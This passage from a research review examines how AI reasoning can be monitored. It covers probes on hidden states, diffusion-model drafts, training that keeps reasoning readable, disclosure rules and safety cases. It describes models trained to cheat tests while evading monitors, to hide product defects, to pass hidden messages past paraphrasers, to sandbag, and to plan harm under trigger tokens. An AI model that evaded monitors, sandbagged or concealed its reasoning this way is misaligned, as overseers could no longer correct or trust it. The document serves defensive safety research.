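Tests on models that reason in writing also suggest that hidden states contain evidence missing from the text. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ran a similar hint test on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They compared probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning beat GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin on the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one on Llama. Probes on the hidden state before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

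This comparison favours the probes. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, which are the easiest for a model that reads the reasoning. They also trained their probes on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, had only a prompt. Ferreira and colleagues gave the model that read the reasoning the same kind of training as their probe. The two performed almost equally well on written arithmetic, but the probe was clearly better on everyday questions.

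The result from before the reasoning began is the most relevant to latent models, because it suggests that a model's tendency to follow a hint is partly settled once it has processed the prompt. A monitor could therefore detect that tendency whatever form the later steps take. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) proposes lightweight probes that could be used to stop an unsafe response while the model is still generating it.

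*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, collects nine tasks on which reading the reasoning isn't enough, such as predicting what a model will do next. Human reviewers and frontier models with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. Probes often did better than models that had only a prompt or a few examples, but so did a simple method that counts words, so the text must have contained some evidence that readers missed. Because the researchers chose tasks that readers find hard, the results don't show how often reading fails in general.

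### Probing for harmful reasoning

Following a hint is fairly harmless. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tried to detect something closer to what overseers fear, a model that behaves well but reasons in its latents about causing harm. Ramjee trained a 124-million-parameter, Coconut-style version of GPT-2 on 10,000 social situations, each with five written steps of moral reasoning and five that considered deception or harm. Training then gradually replaced the written steps with latents.

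Two invented tokens in the prompt controlled which reasoning the model learned and how it then acted. Ramjee calls them T and O:

| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | 12.4% |

The model's actions look almost normal with T alone, but adding O makes most of them immoral. Ramjee can therefore label the T condition as dangerous without interpreting any latents.

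Ramjee trained a separate probe on each of six latents to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with only O. He then tested the probes on prompts with only T and prompts with neither, where the model acts much the same. The probe on the first latent was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell at every later latent, to 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something immoral early and then suppresses it, and he recommends that monitors focus on early latents.

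His design doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. In both training and testing, one group of prompts contains T and the other doesn't, so a probe could succeed by detecting that T was in the prompt, and this trace might naturally fade with each latent step. Training the model with a third token that leads to harmless reasoning would help separate the two explanations. The model can also attend to T directly when it answers, so its behaviour with both tokens doesn't prove that the latents contain an immoral plan.

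Even if the probe does detect immoral reasoning, 89.4% accuracy wouldn't be enough for routine use. If one response in 1,000 were dangerous and the probe were equally accurate on dangerous and safe responses, it would raise about 106 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones per 1,000 responses, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Ramjee also notes that the results may not carry over to larger models, other latent architectures or misalignment that nobody deliberately trained.

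### Problems nobody trained a probe for

A probe measures one property, which someone has to choose in advance. A reader of text can notice things nobody thought to look for. Suppose a coding agent writes that the licence check depends on the date, so it will change the system clock. A language model told to report anything suspicious could flag this, even if no developer had thought of the trick. A probe for hint use would only score the same step for hint use.

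A probe can detect misbehaviour without being trained on examples of it. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described probes that detected when models with a hidden trigger were about to misbehave. Their training data consisted of answers to simple yes-or-no questions and never included the trigger or the misbehaviour. But the researchers still had to guess which distinction would matter and build a labelled dataset around it.

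Labels are hardest to get for the most serious problems. Ferreira and colleagues could remove a hint and see whether the answer changed, but a developer can't remove a model's intention to sabotage a project and rerun the model, and may never have seen a real example. Developers therefore have to train probes for such behaviour on artificial cases like Ramjee's, in which the model may differ from a dangerous one in ways that affect the probe's results.

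A prompted reader doesn't need labels. On GSM8K, Qwen3-14B reached 0.88 with no training examples, slightly below the probe's 0.91. But it was given precise instructions about what to look for, and a reader can miss a problem if it isn't told what kind of evidence to expect. Text is also more useful in an investigation. A probe's score of 0.97 might give the security team reason to look, but it wouldn't show what the agent was planning or which systems it had already accessed.

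Probes are worth using alongside a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, because they take little compute and can catch cases in which the text is misleading. They are a weak substitute for that monitor. Training pressure can also weaken monitors that use hidden states, much as it can weaken those that read text.

### A model that writes by revising

Some architectures move computation out of the text but still produce text. DiffusionGemma, an experimental open model that Google released in June 2026, produces readable reasoning but doesn't write it from left to right. Its main attraction is speed. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) report in *DiffusionGemma* that it generates text up to four times as fast as an ordinary model on graphics processors. It works on 256 tokens at once, whereas an ordinary model has to load its weights from memory for each new token.

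Based on the descriptions by Engels and colleagues and in Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*, it generates text as follows:

1. The software fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens.
2. The model processes the whole canvas together with the prompt and computes probabilities for every position. Each position can draw on all the others, including later ones.
3. The software samples a token for every position. It keeps the ones the model is sure about and replaces the rest with new random tokens.
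4. The model processes the canvas again. It also receives a vector for each position that blends the candidate words according to their probability.
5. When the predictions have settled, or after 48 passes, the canvas becomes fixed text, and the software starts a new one.

The rule in step 3 uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is certain of a token. The software sorts the positions from lowest entropy *H* to highest and keeps as many as it can while:

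ΣH − (largest H) ≤ 0.1

Suppose five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 1.2. The software keeps the first four because their total entropy minus the largest value is 0.49 − 0.4 = 0.09, which is within the limit. Adding the fifth would raise the result to 1.69 − 1.2 = 0.49, which is over the limit, so that position gets a new random token. The software applies the rule again on every pass, so a position it has kept can still change later.

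Engels and colleagues judged the blended vectors largely readable. Counting them as readable makes DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, rather than 28.6 times. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up by other researchers, supports that judgment. With more passes and a more cautious sampling rule, the model largely kept its performance when each vector contained only the single most likely word.

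The same researchers did find rare cases where the other words mattered. When they asked for a palindrome made of whole words, the canvas at first contained a sentence about falling leaves, while "All for one and one for all" gradually gained probability in the blended vectors and then replaced it. Removing the second phrase from the vectors prevented the switch. A person could still read the alternatives in the vectors, however, and the researchers found no sign of complex reasoning that was unreadable.

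### Whether DiffusionGemma is harder to monitor

Engels and colleagues ran the public part of OpenAI's monitorability suite on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. A monitor read each model's chain of thought and output, and its g-mean² scores for the two models were similar. DiffusionGemma wrote less on every test, which probably lowered its scores, since shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor.

The result is encouraging but covers little of what overseers care about. Engels and colleagues could use only six of the 12 public datasets. They dropped five, including the one on sandbagging, because at least one of the models didn't respond enough to the change being tested. They dropped another, the only test of lying about a completed task, because DiffusionGemma never lied. The remaining tests concern hints, a user's opinion, and the theorems or physical laws needed to solve a problem.

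Most responses in these tests also covered several canvases. Once a canvas is complete, its text is fixed and the model has to build on it, as other models build on text they have already written. A response of 2,560 tokens contains ten canvases, so a monitor can read an intermediate result at least nine times before the end. Reasoning that is harder to follow would happen within a canvas, which the tests didn't examine separately.

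The final text in a canvas can be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before explaining. Its early drafts gave 9, but after filling in the explanation later in the text, it changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The finished text puts the answer before the explanation, even though the model wrote the explanation before it settled on 8.

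In another test, the model continued a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and had to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some successful attempts, it wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next terms and only then replaced it. The 3 was a necessary step in the reasoning but never appeared in the output, so a monitor would have to read the drafts to find it.

The order of the drafts is also hard to follow. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured how closely the order in which the software first accepted tokens matched their order in the text, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. Mathematics, code and prose scored between 0.43 and 0.60, and JSON, a structured data format, scored about 0. On mathematics problems the software accepted about 25 tokens at a time, so the order within each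 batch is unknown.

Sometimes the answer settles before the reasoning that is supposed to support it. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* reports that this happened mostly on easier problems, where replacing parts of the reasoning with random tokens seldom changed the answer. On harder problems the answer usually settled after the reasoning, as an overseer would want. The drafts could therefore give a monitor a record of which settled first, which an ordinary chain of thought lacks. But storing and reading every draft would take a lot of storage and compute, and Engels and colleagues haven't tried it in a production monitor.

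Researchers in a follow-up study trained probes for 56 concepts on Gemma 4 and found that most still worked on DiffusionGemma, despite its different architecture. This is probably because DiffusionGemma is a further-trained version of Gemma 4, so probes might not transfer as well to a diffusion model trained from scratch.

Engels and colleagues conclude in *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* that the model isn't significantly less transparent than Gemma overall. But they consider it harder to work out how one draft leads to the next than to follow a model that writes in order. They don't know whether their results reflect text diffusion in general or only this model's training. Future models may also use much larger canvases. A canvas of several thousand tokens could hold an entire plan, and a monitor that reads only finished text couldn't detect it until the model stopped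 revising.

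## Keeping reasoning readable through design, training and disclosure

Monitors that work without written reasoning are still unreliable, so some researchers are trying to keep models reasoning in a form people can read. Several of their proposals change a model's architecture or training. Under others, the developer still makes those choices but tells outsiders what it has changed and how the change affects monitoring.

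### Mixing latent and written steps

A hybrid model reasons partly in hidden states (latents) and partly in words. Coconut can already work this way, because its developers can switch it to text after any number of latents. When Hao and colleagues did so, they could see which next steps the model was considering. On this basis, Schulz (2025) suggests in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that a hybrid model could act as its own interpreter. But the text after the switch continues the reasoning and may not describe the latents that came before it.

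A developer could also make such a model write something after every few latents. If Gemma 3 1B, with its bound of 4,490 per pass, could take 1,000 latent steps in a row, its longest unreadable computation could run through 1,001 passes. Writing after every four latents would seem to reduce this to five passes:

5 × 4,490 = 22,450

However, this figure holds only if the software deletes the old latents, and any hidden states computed from them, once the model has written its text. Otherwise later passes can attend to the old latents, and a long computation can keep growing without passing through the written text. Deleting the latents would force the model to write down anything it still needed. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all keep their latents until the answer.

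Another option is to reserve some latent slots for monitoring. In a model with eight latents, six could be free, while the other two would be trained to hold enough information for a decoder to write out the model's plan. This is only a suggestion so far. The nearest working system is SIM-CoT, whose decoder supervises every latent during training, and even that decoder wrote repetitive and often irrelevant text when Ferreira and colleagues used it for monitoring. The model could also put a harmless summary in the reserved slots and do its actual reasoning in the free ones. An overseer could test whether the reserved slots affect the answer by swapping them between problems, but this wouldn't show what the free slots were doing.

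### Designs that rely on a frozen model

Schulz collects several other ways to discourage private codes. Most add a model whose weights stay frozen during training, so it can't learn a new code. The table gives their status as of his October 2025 roadmap.

| Design | How it works | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | A frozen model rewrites the chain of thought before the reasoning model uses it | Built and tested |
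| Task decomposition | Separate copies of a model solve parts of a task, and each sees only what its part needs | Built; improved monitoring in some tests |
| Mind and mask | One model reasons, and another writes the answer from a paraphrase of that reasoning | Partly built |
| Incremental steering | A frozen model takes over the reasoning at a random point | Suggested |
| Trusted KV caching | Cached states from a frozen copy replace those of the model in training | Suggested |

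In incremental steering, training rewards only the last step the model writes before a frozen model takes over. A step written in a private code would be useless to the frozen model, so it would earn no reward. The same should apply to latents, since an ordinary frozen model has only received word vectors as input. But developers would lose most of the speed that latent reasoning offers.

Paraphrasing gives weaker protection. In one experiment Schulz cites, two models trained against a paraphraser still learned to pass hidden messages through it. Paraphrasing also can't affect reasoning that a model never writes down.

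*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* addresses that problem by proposing to teach models to end a forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. The model would then have less hidden computation available, and the researchers expect it would write out more of its reasoning. They were still looking for collaborators when they published the idea. Even if it works, the model would still use its full depth for difficult tokens, which may matter most for oversight.

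### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Developers usually try to protect written reasoning by leaving it out of the reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This stage uses no labels or monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

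For each prompt *x*, the model produces *n* chains of thought *z*, each followed by an output *o*. The software then calculates how likely each output would have been after every one of the *n* chains. If π is the probability the model gives an output and |*o*ᵢ| is the output's length in tokens, the reward for pair *i* is:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single token with a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.275) ≈ 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would reveal nothing about the output that the prompt didn't.

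The full objective concentrates on the least informative chains and limits how much the model can change:

maximise LCVaR_α(r), subject to D_χ²(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

LCVaR is the average reward over the lowest-scoring share α of the chains, and α was 75% in most experiments. D_χ² measures how far the model's output probabilities after a given chain have moved from the starting model's, and ε is the limit on D_χ². Without this limit, the model could earn rewards by giving its words new private meanings.

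Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons:

- They had trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to keep its reasoning short.
- They had trained Qwen2.5-7B to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor.
- They had trained another copy of GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and described a monitor that would catch it.

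| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | Judge's score for the reasoning, out of 4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Training against a monitor | Solutions that cheat the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Training against a monitor | Cheating solutions that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | Replies that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
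| Documents about monitoring | Such denials that a monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The shortened reasoning had scored 3.79 before the damage, so training recovered a little over half of a small loss. It also kept 80% of the token reduction. Recovery was weaker on other tests, at 42% on general-knowledge questions and 24% on competition mathematics.

On the programming tasks, undetected cheats fell from about 85% to about 17% of all solutions. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Without the limit on changes in behaviour, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but falsely flagged 20.1% of other solutions, compared with 3.9% with the limit.

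A control that only rewarded longer reasoning did about as well on the shortened model, but not on the other two. On the programming tasks, the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheats when the control's reasoning was about as long, so the gains there came from something other than length.

The method also helped models with undamaged reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a text monitor predicted whether a reply would be safe with 74.6% balanced accuracy, up from 63.8%. A probe on the hidden states improved from 71.4% to 80.2%, so training the text can also make hidden states easier to use.

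All this evidence comes from open models well short of the frontier. Anwar and colleagues haven't established whether the gains last through further training or hold for a model that actively tries to evade monitoring. Other training methods look promising. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three, including one that rewards a model when a monitor judges it correctly, and reports that measured monitorability generally rose. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* proposes two ways to keep training on outputs from affecting the reasoning. These improved both monitorability and task performance.

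### Whether the reward could work without text

The formula doesn't require *z* to be text, but it would fail on a model like Coconut, which always produces the same latents for a given prompt. Every *z* would be identical, so every reward would be log 1 = 0. A developer would have to add randomness to the latents before the method could train the model. Models that generate pictures from random noise already have this randomness.

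Even then, the reward would make the latents more informative without making them more readable. Anwar and colleagues distinguish three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning lacks the relevant information, the information is there but nobody can understand it, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear reasoning. Their method mainly addresses the lack of information. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, shows that a chain of thought must carry some information about the output for monitoring to work, but that this isn't enough.

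Most words already have meanings that people share, and the limit on D_χ² discourages the model from changing them, but latents have no such meanings to preserve. Most latent visual tokens currently have little effect on the answer, so this reward might simply move more of the reasoning into vectors that nobody can read.

Pictures are more promising because they start out readable. However, information in faint textures would count toward the reward as much as information in a visible route. A developer could redraw each picture from its visible content before calculating the reward, so that only the visible content counted. Nobody has tested this on a model that reasons with pictures.

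### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its models' reasoning readable unless the company reports changes to its architectures and training. In September 2026, a week after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies do three things.

Companies would regularly report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, using opaque serial depth or some equally informative disclosure. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal research prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes included because a company can abandon an unreadable architecture more easily early in development. An outside evaluator would verify the figures. Interviews with employees and a way for them to report false statements might be enough for the evaluator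 to do this without seeing the architecture.

Companies would also publish evidence about how monitorable these models are, and outside experts would check the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases a model's depth. One test would compare a model's overall ability with its ability when it can't reason in writing. If a new architecture raised the ability without written reasoning much faster than past trends would predict, it would probably be moving reasoning out of the text.

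Finally, companies would publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would explain how they identify such architectures, what evidence would show that one is still monitorable, and how they weigh monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers each company devotes to these architectures.

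OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's would not meet this standard, because no outsider has verified it. Such outside review has a precedent in Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assessed OpenAI's evidence about a training mistake that had exposed reasoning to the reward, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

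The industry's own recommendations are milder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* in January 2026. The *Issue Brief* recommends that companies develop monitorability tests and report the results in model cards "as appropriate". It also advises them, all else being equal, not to train reasoning to look nice and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial computations. This preference would last until interpretability methods provide similar insight, which the Forum says they don't yet do.

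Companies have partly followed this advice. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite. OpenAI also devoted a chapter of Astra's system card to monitorability, including tests by the UK AI Security Institute. But the Forum doesn't ask for depth figures, outside verification or reports on internal prototypes. Its "all else equal" condition also creates a large exception, because a company would normally consider a latent architecture only for better performance or lower costs.

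According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already has developers report on monitorability to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The report should include a summary of new architectures that materially improve capability or efficiency, and information that affects how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to people. A developer that adopted looping would therefore probably have to describe it if the gain was substantial, and would have to report a loss of legibility whatever the cause.

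This goes further than the Forum's brief in one respect, since the report goes to a regulator. But signing the code is voluntary, the public may never see the report, and the code doesn't set a standard measure such as depth. The code also may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures under the AI Act. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still largely define for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. A company could truthfully report that its model passed a monitorability test without revealing that it chose an easy one. Redwood's proposal would partly fix this by letting outside experts run their own tests.

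### A safety case in two parts

Disclosure is more useful if it feeds into an argument about whether a model is safe. In a safety case, a developer sets out claims and evidence for why its system probably won't cause a catastrophe. Schulz proposes one that rests on two claims:

- Inability: the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought.
- Visibility: if the model uses its chain of thought for something that could cause a catastrophe, a monitor will detect it.

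To rule out self-exfiltration, for example, a developer would test whether the model could copy its weights out of the company's servers without writing down any intermediate steps. The developer would then test whether a monitor could catch the attempt when the model did write them down. The written reasoning wouldn't have to be a faithful record of everything the model computed, as long as the model couldn't work out the dangerous part without writing it down.

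Latent reasoning threatens the inability claim first. Schulz's tests of what a model can do without text cover latent reasoning too, so a developer would run them with all loops or latent steps switched on. If the model still couldn't do anything catastrophic, the safety case would still hold for the new architecture. This might be realistic for a model with a few loops. But if the model could carry out a catastrophic attack using only latent reasoning, even perfect monitoring of its text would give no protection.

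A developer might try to defend the inability claim by counting latents as part of the chain of thought and testing the model without them. But the visibility claim would then fail, because a text monitor can't read those latents. To restore it, the developer would need a separate model that translates the latents into text. Schulz considers this option but leaves open how to train such a translator and check its accuracy. Current verbalizers are far too unreliable for this purpose.

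The inability claim can weaken even for models that still write out their reasoning. Astra, for example, can solve much harder problems without written reasoning than its predecessor could. This ability is still far short of what it would need to steal its own weights, but the gap is shrinking.

The claim is also difficult to test. Testers may overestimate a model's silent ability if it can use its answer as a scratchpad, or underestimate it if they forget that filler tokens can help the model compute. The model may also sandbag, meaning fail on purpose, and OpenAI's tests of Astra showed how hard this can be to catch. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing, unless the developer can reliably detect sandbagging.

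The visibility claim also needs demanding tests. Schulz argues that testers should explain the monitor to the model, give it evasion strategies and private space to plan, and search automatically for prompts that help it evade the monitor. A deployed model could find such strategies in ordinary text, including research papers about monitoring. These difficulties already affect current practice, since OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases and has so far relied partly on the chain of thought to provide it.

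### The case against restraint

One argument against avoiding latent reasoning is that readable reasoning is expensive. Companies pay for every token a model produces, and latents can replace many written tokens. If latent reasoning also made models more capable, companies that refused to use it would give up useful work as well as money.

So far, the benefits are too small to make this argument compelling. On most of the larger research models, silent latent reasoning is still less accurate than written reasoning, and carrying hidden states alongside text has brought only modest gains. Developers can also keep reasoning in text while using less compute. Anwar and colleagues recovered over half of the monitorability lost to shorter reasoning while keeping most of the savings. This reply would be much weaker if latent reasoning showed a large gain at frontier scale.

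Competition is a harder problem. A company that avoids an efficient architecture bears the whole burden, while its rivals share the benefit of a safer industry and can use the architecture themselves. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* treats this as a collective action problem and discusses three ways for companies to coordinate. Disclosure can help them coordinate, because a company has more reason to hold back if it can check that its competitors are doing the same. Disclosure is also a much smaller sacrifice than restraint, although companies would have to reveal some information about their designs. But companies that learned a rival had gained from latent reasoning might adopt it too, so disclosure without an agreement on limits could speed up the race.

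Others doubt that written reasoning was ever going to be a lasting safeguard. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* raises the possibility that more reinforcement learning will make monitoring unviable even without latent reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor*, thinks it very likely that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring won't be able to do what OpenAI now relies on it to do. draganover notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond it. On this view, researchers should focus on reading activations, which will exist whatever form the reasoning takes.

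Mowshowitz sees no promising backup plan for overseeing models without written reasoning. Probes need someone to decide in advance what to look for, and trained verbalizers get many details wrong. A company that gave up written reasoning now would be relying on methods that don't yet work well enough. Keeping it for a few more years would give researchers time to improve them.

Written reasoning also helps researchers develop and test methods for reading activations. SIM-CoT trained its decoder on written solutions, and the clearest tests of the logit lens on latents compared its results with arithmetic steps the researchers already knew. If frontier models stopped writing out their reasoning, researchers would have far fewer known answers to check new methods against.

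Finally, people outside AI companies also need to understand a model's reasoning. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that more capable systems mustn't come at the expense of systems that people can scrutinise. After an incident like the breach of Hugging Face, outside investigators can read a transcript and argue about what it means. With a probe score or a verbalizer's summary, they would first have to check whether the tool had worked on that model, probably with help from the company they were investigating.
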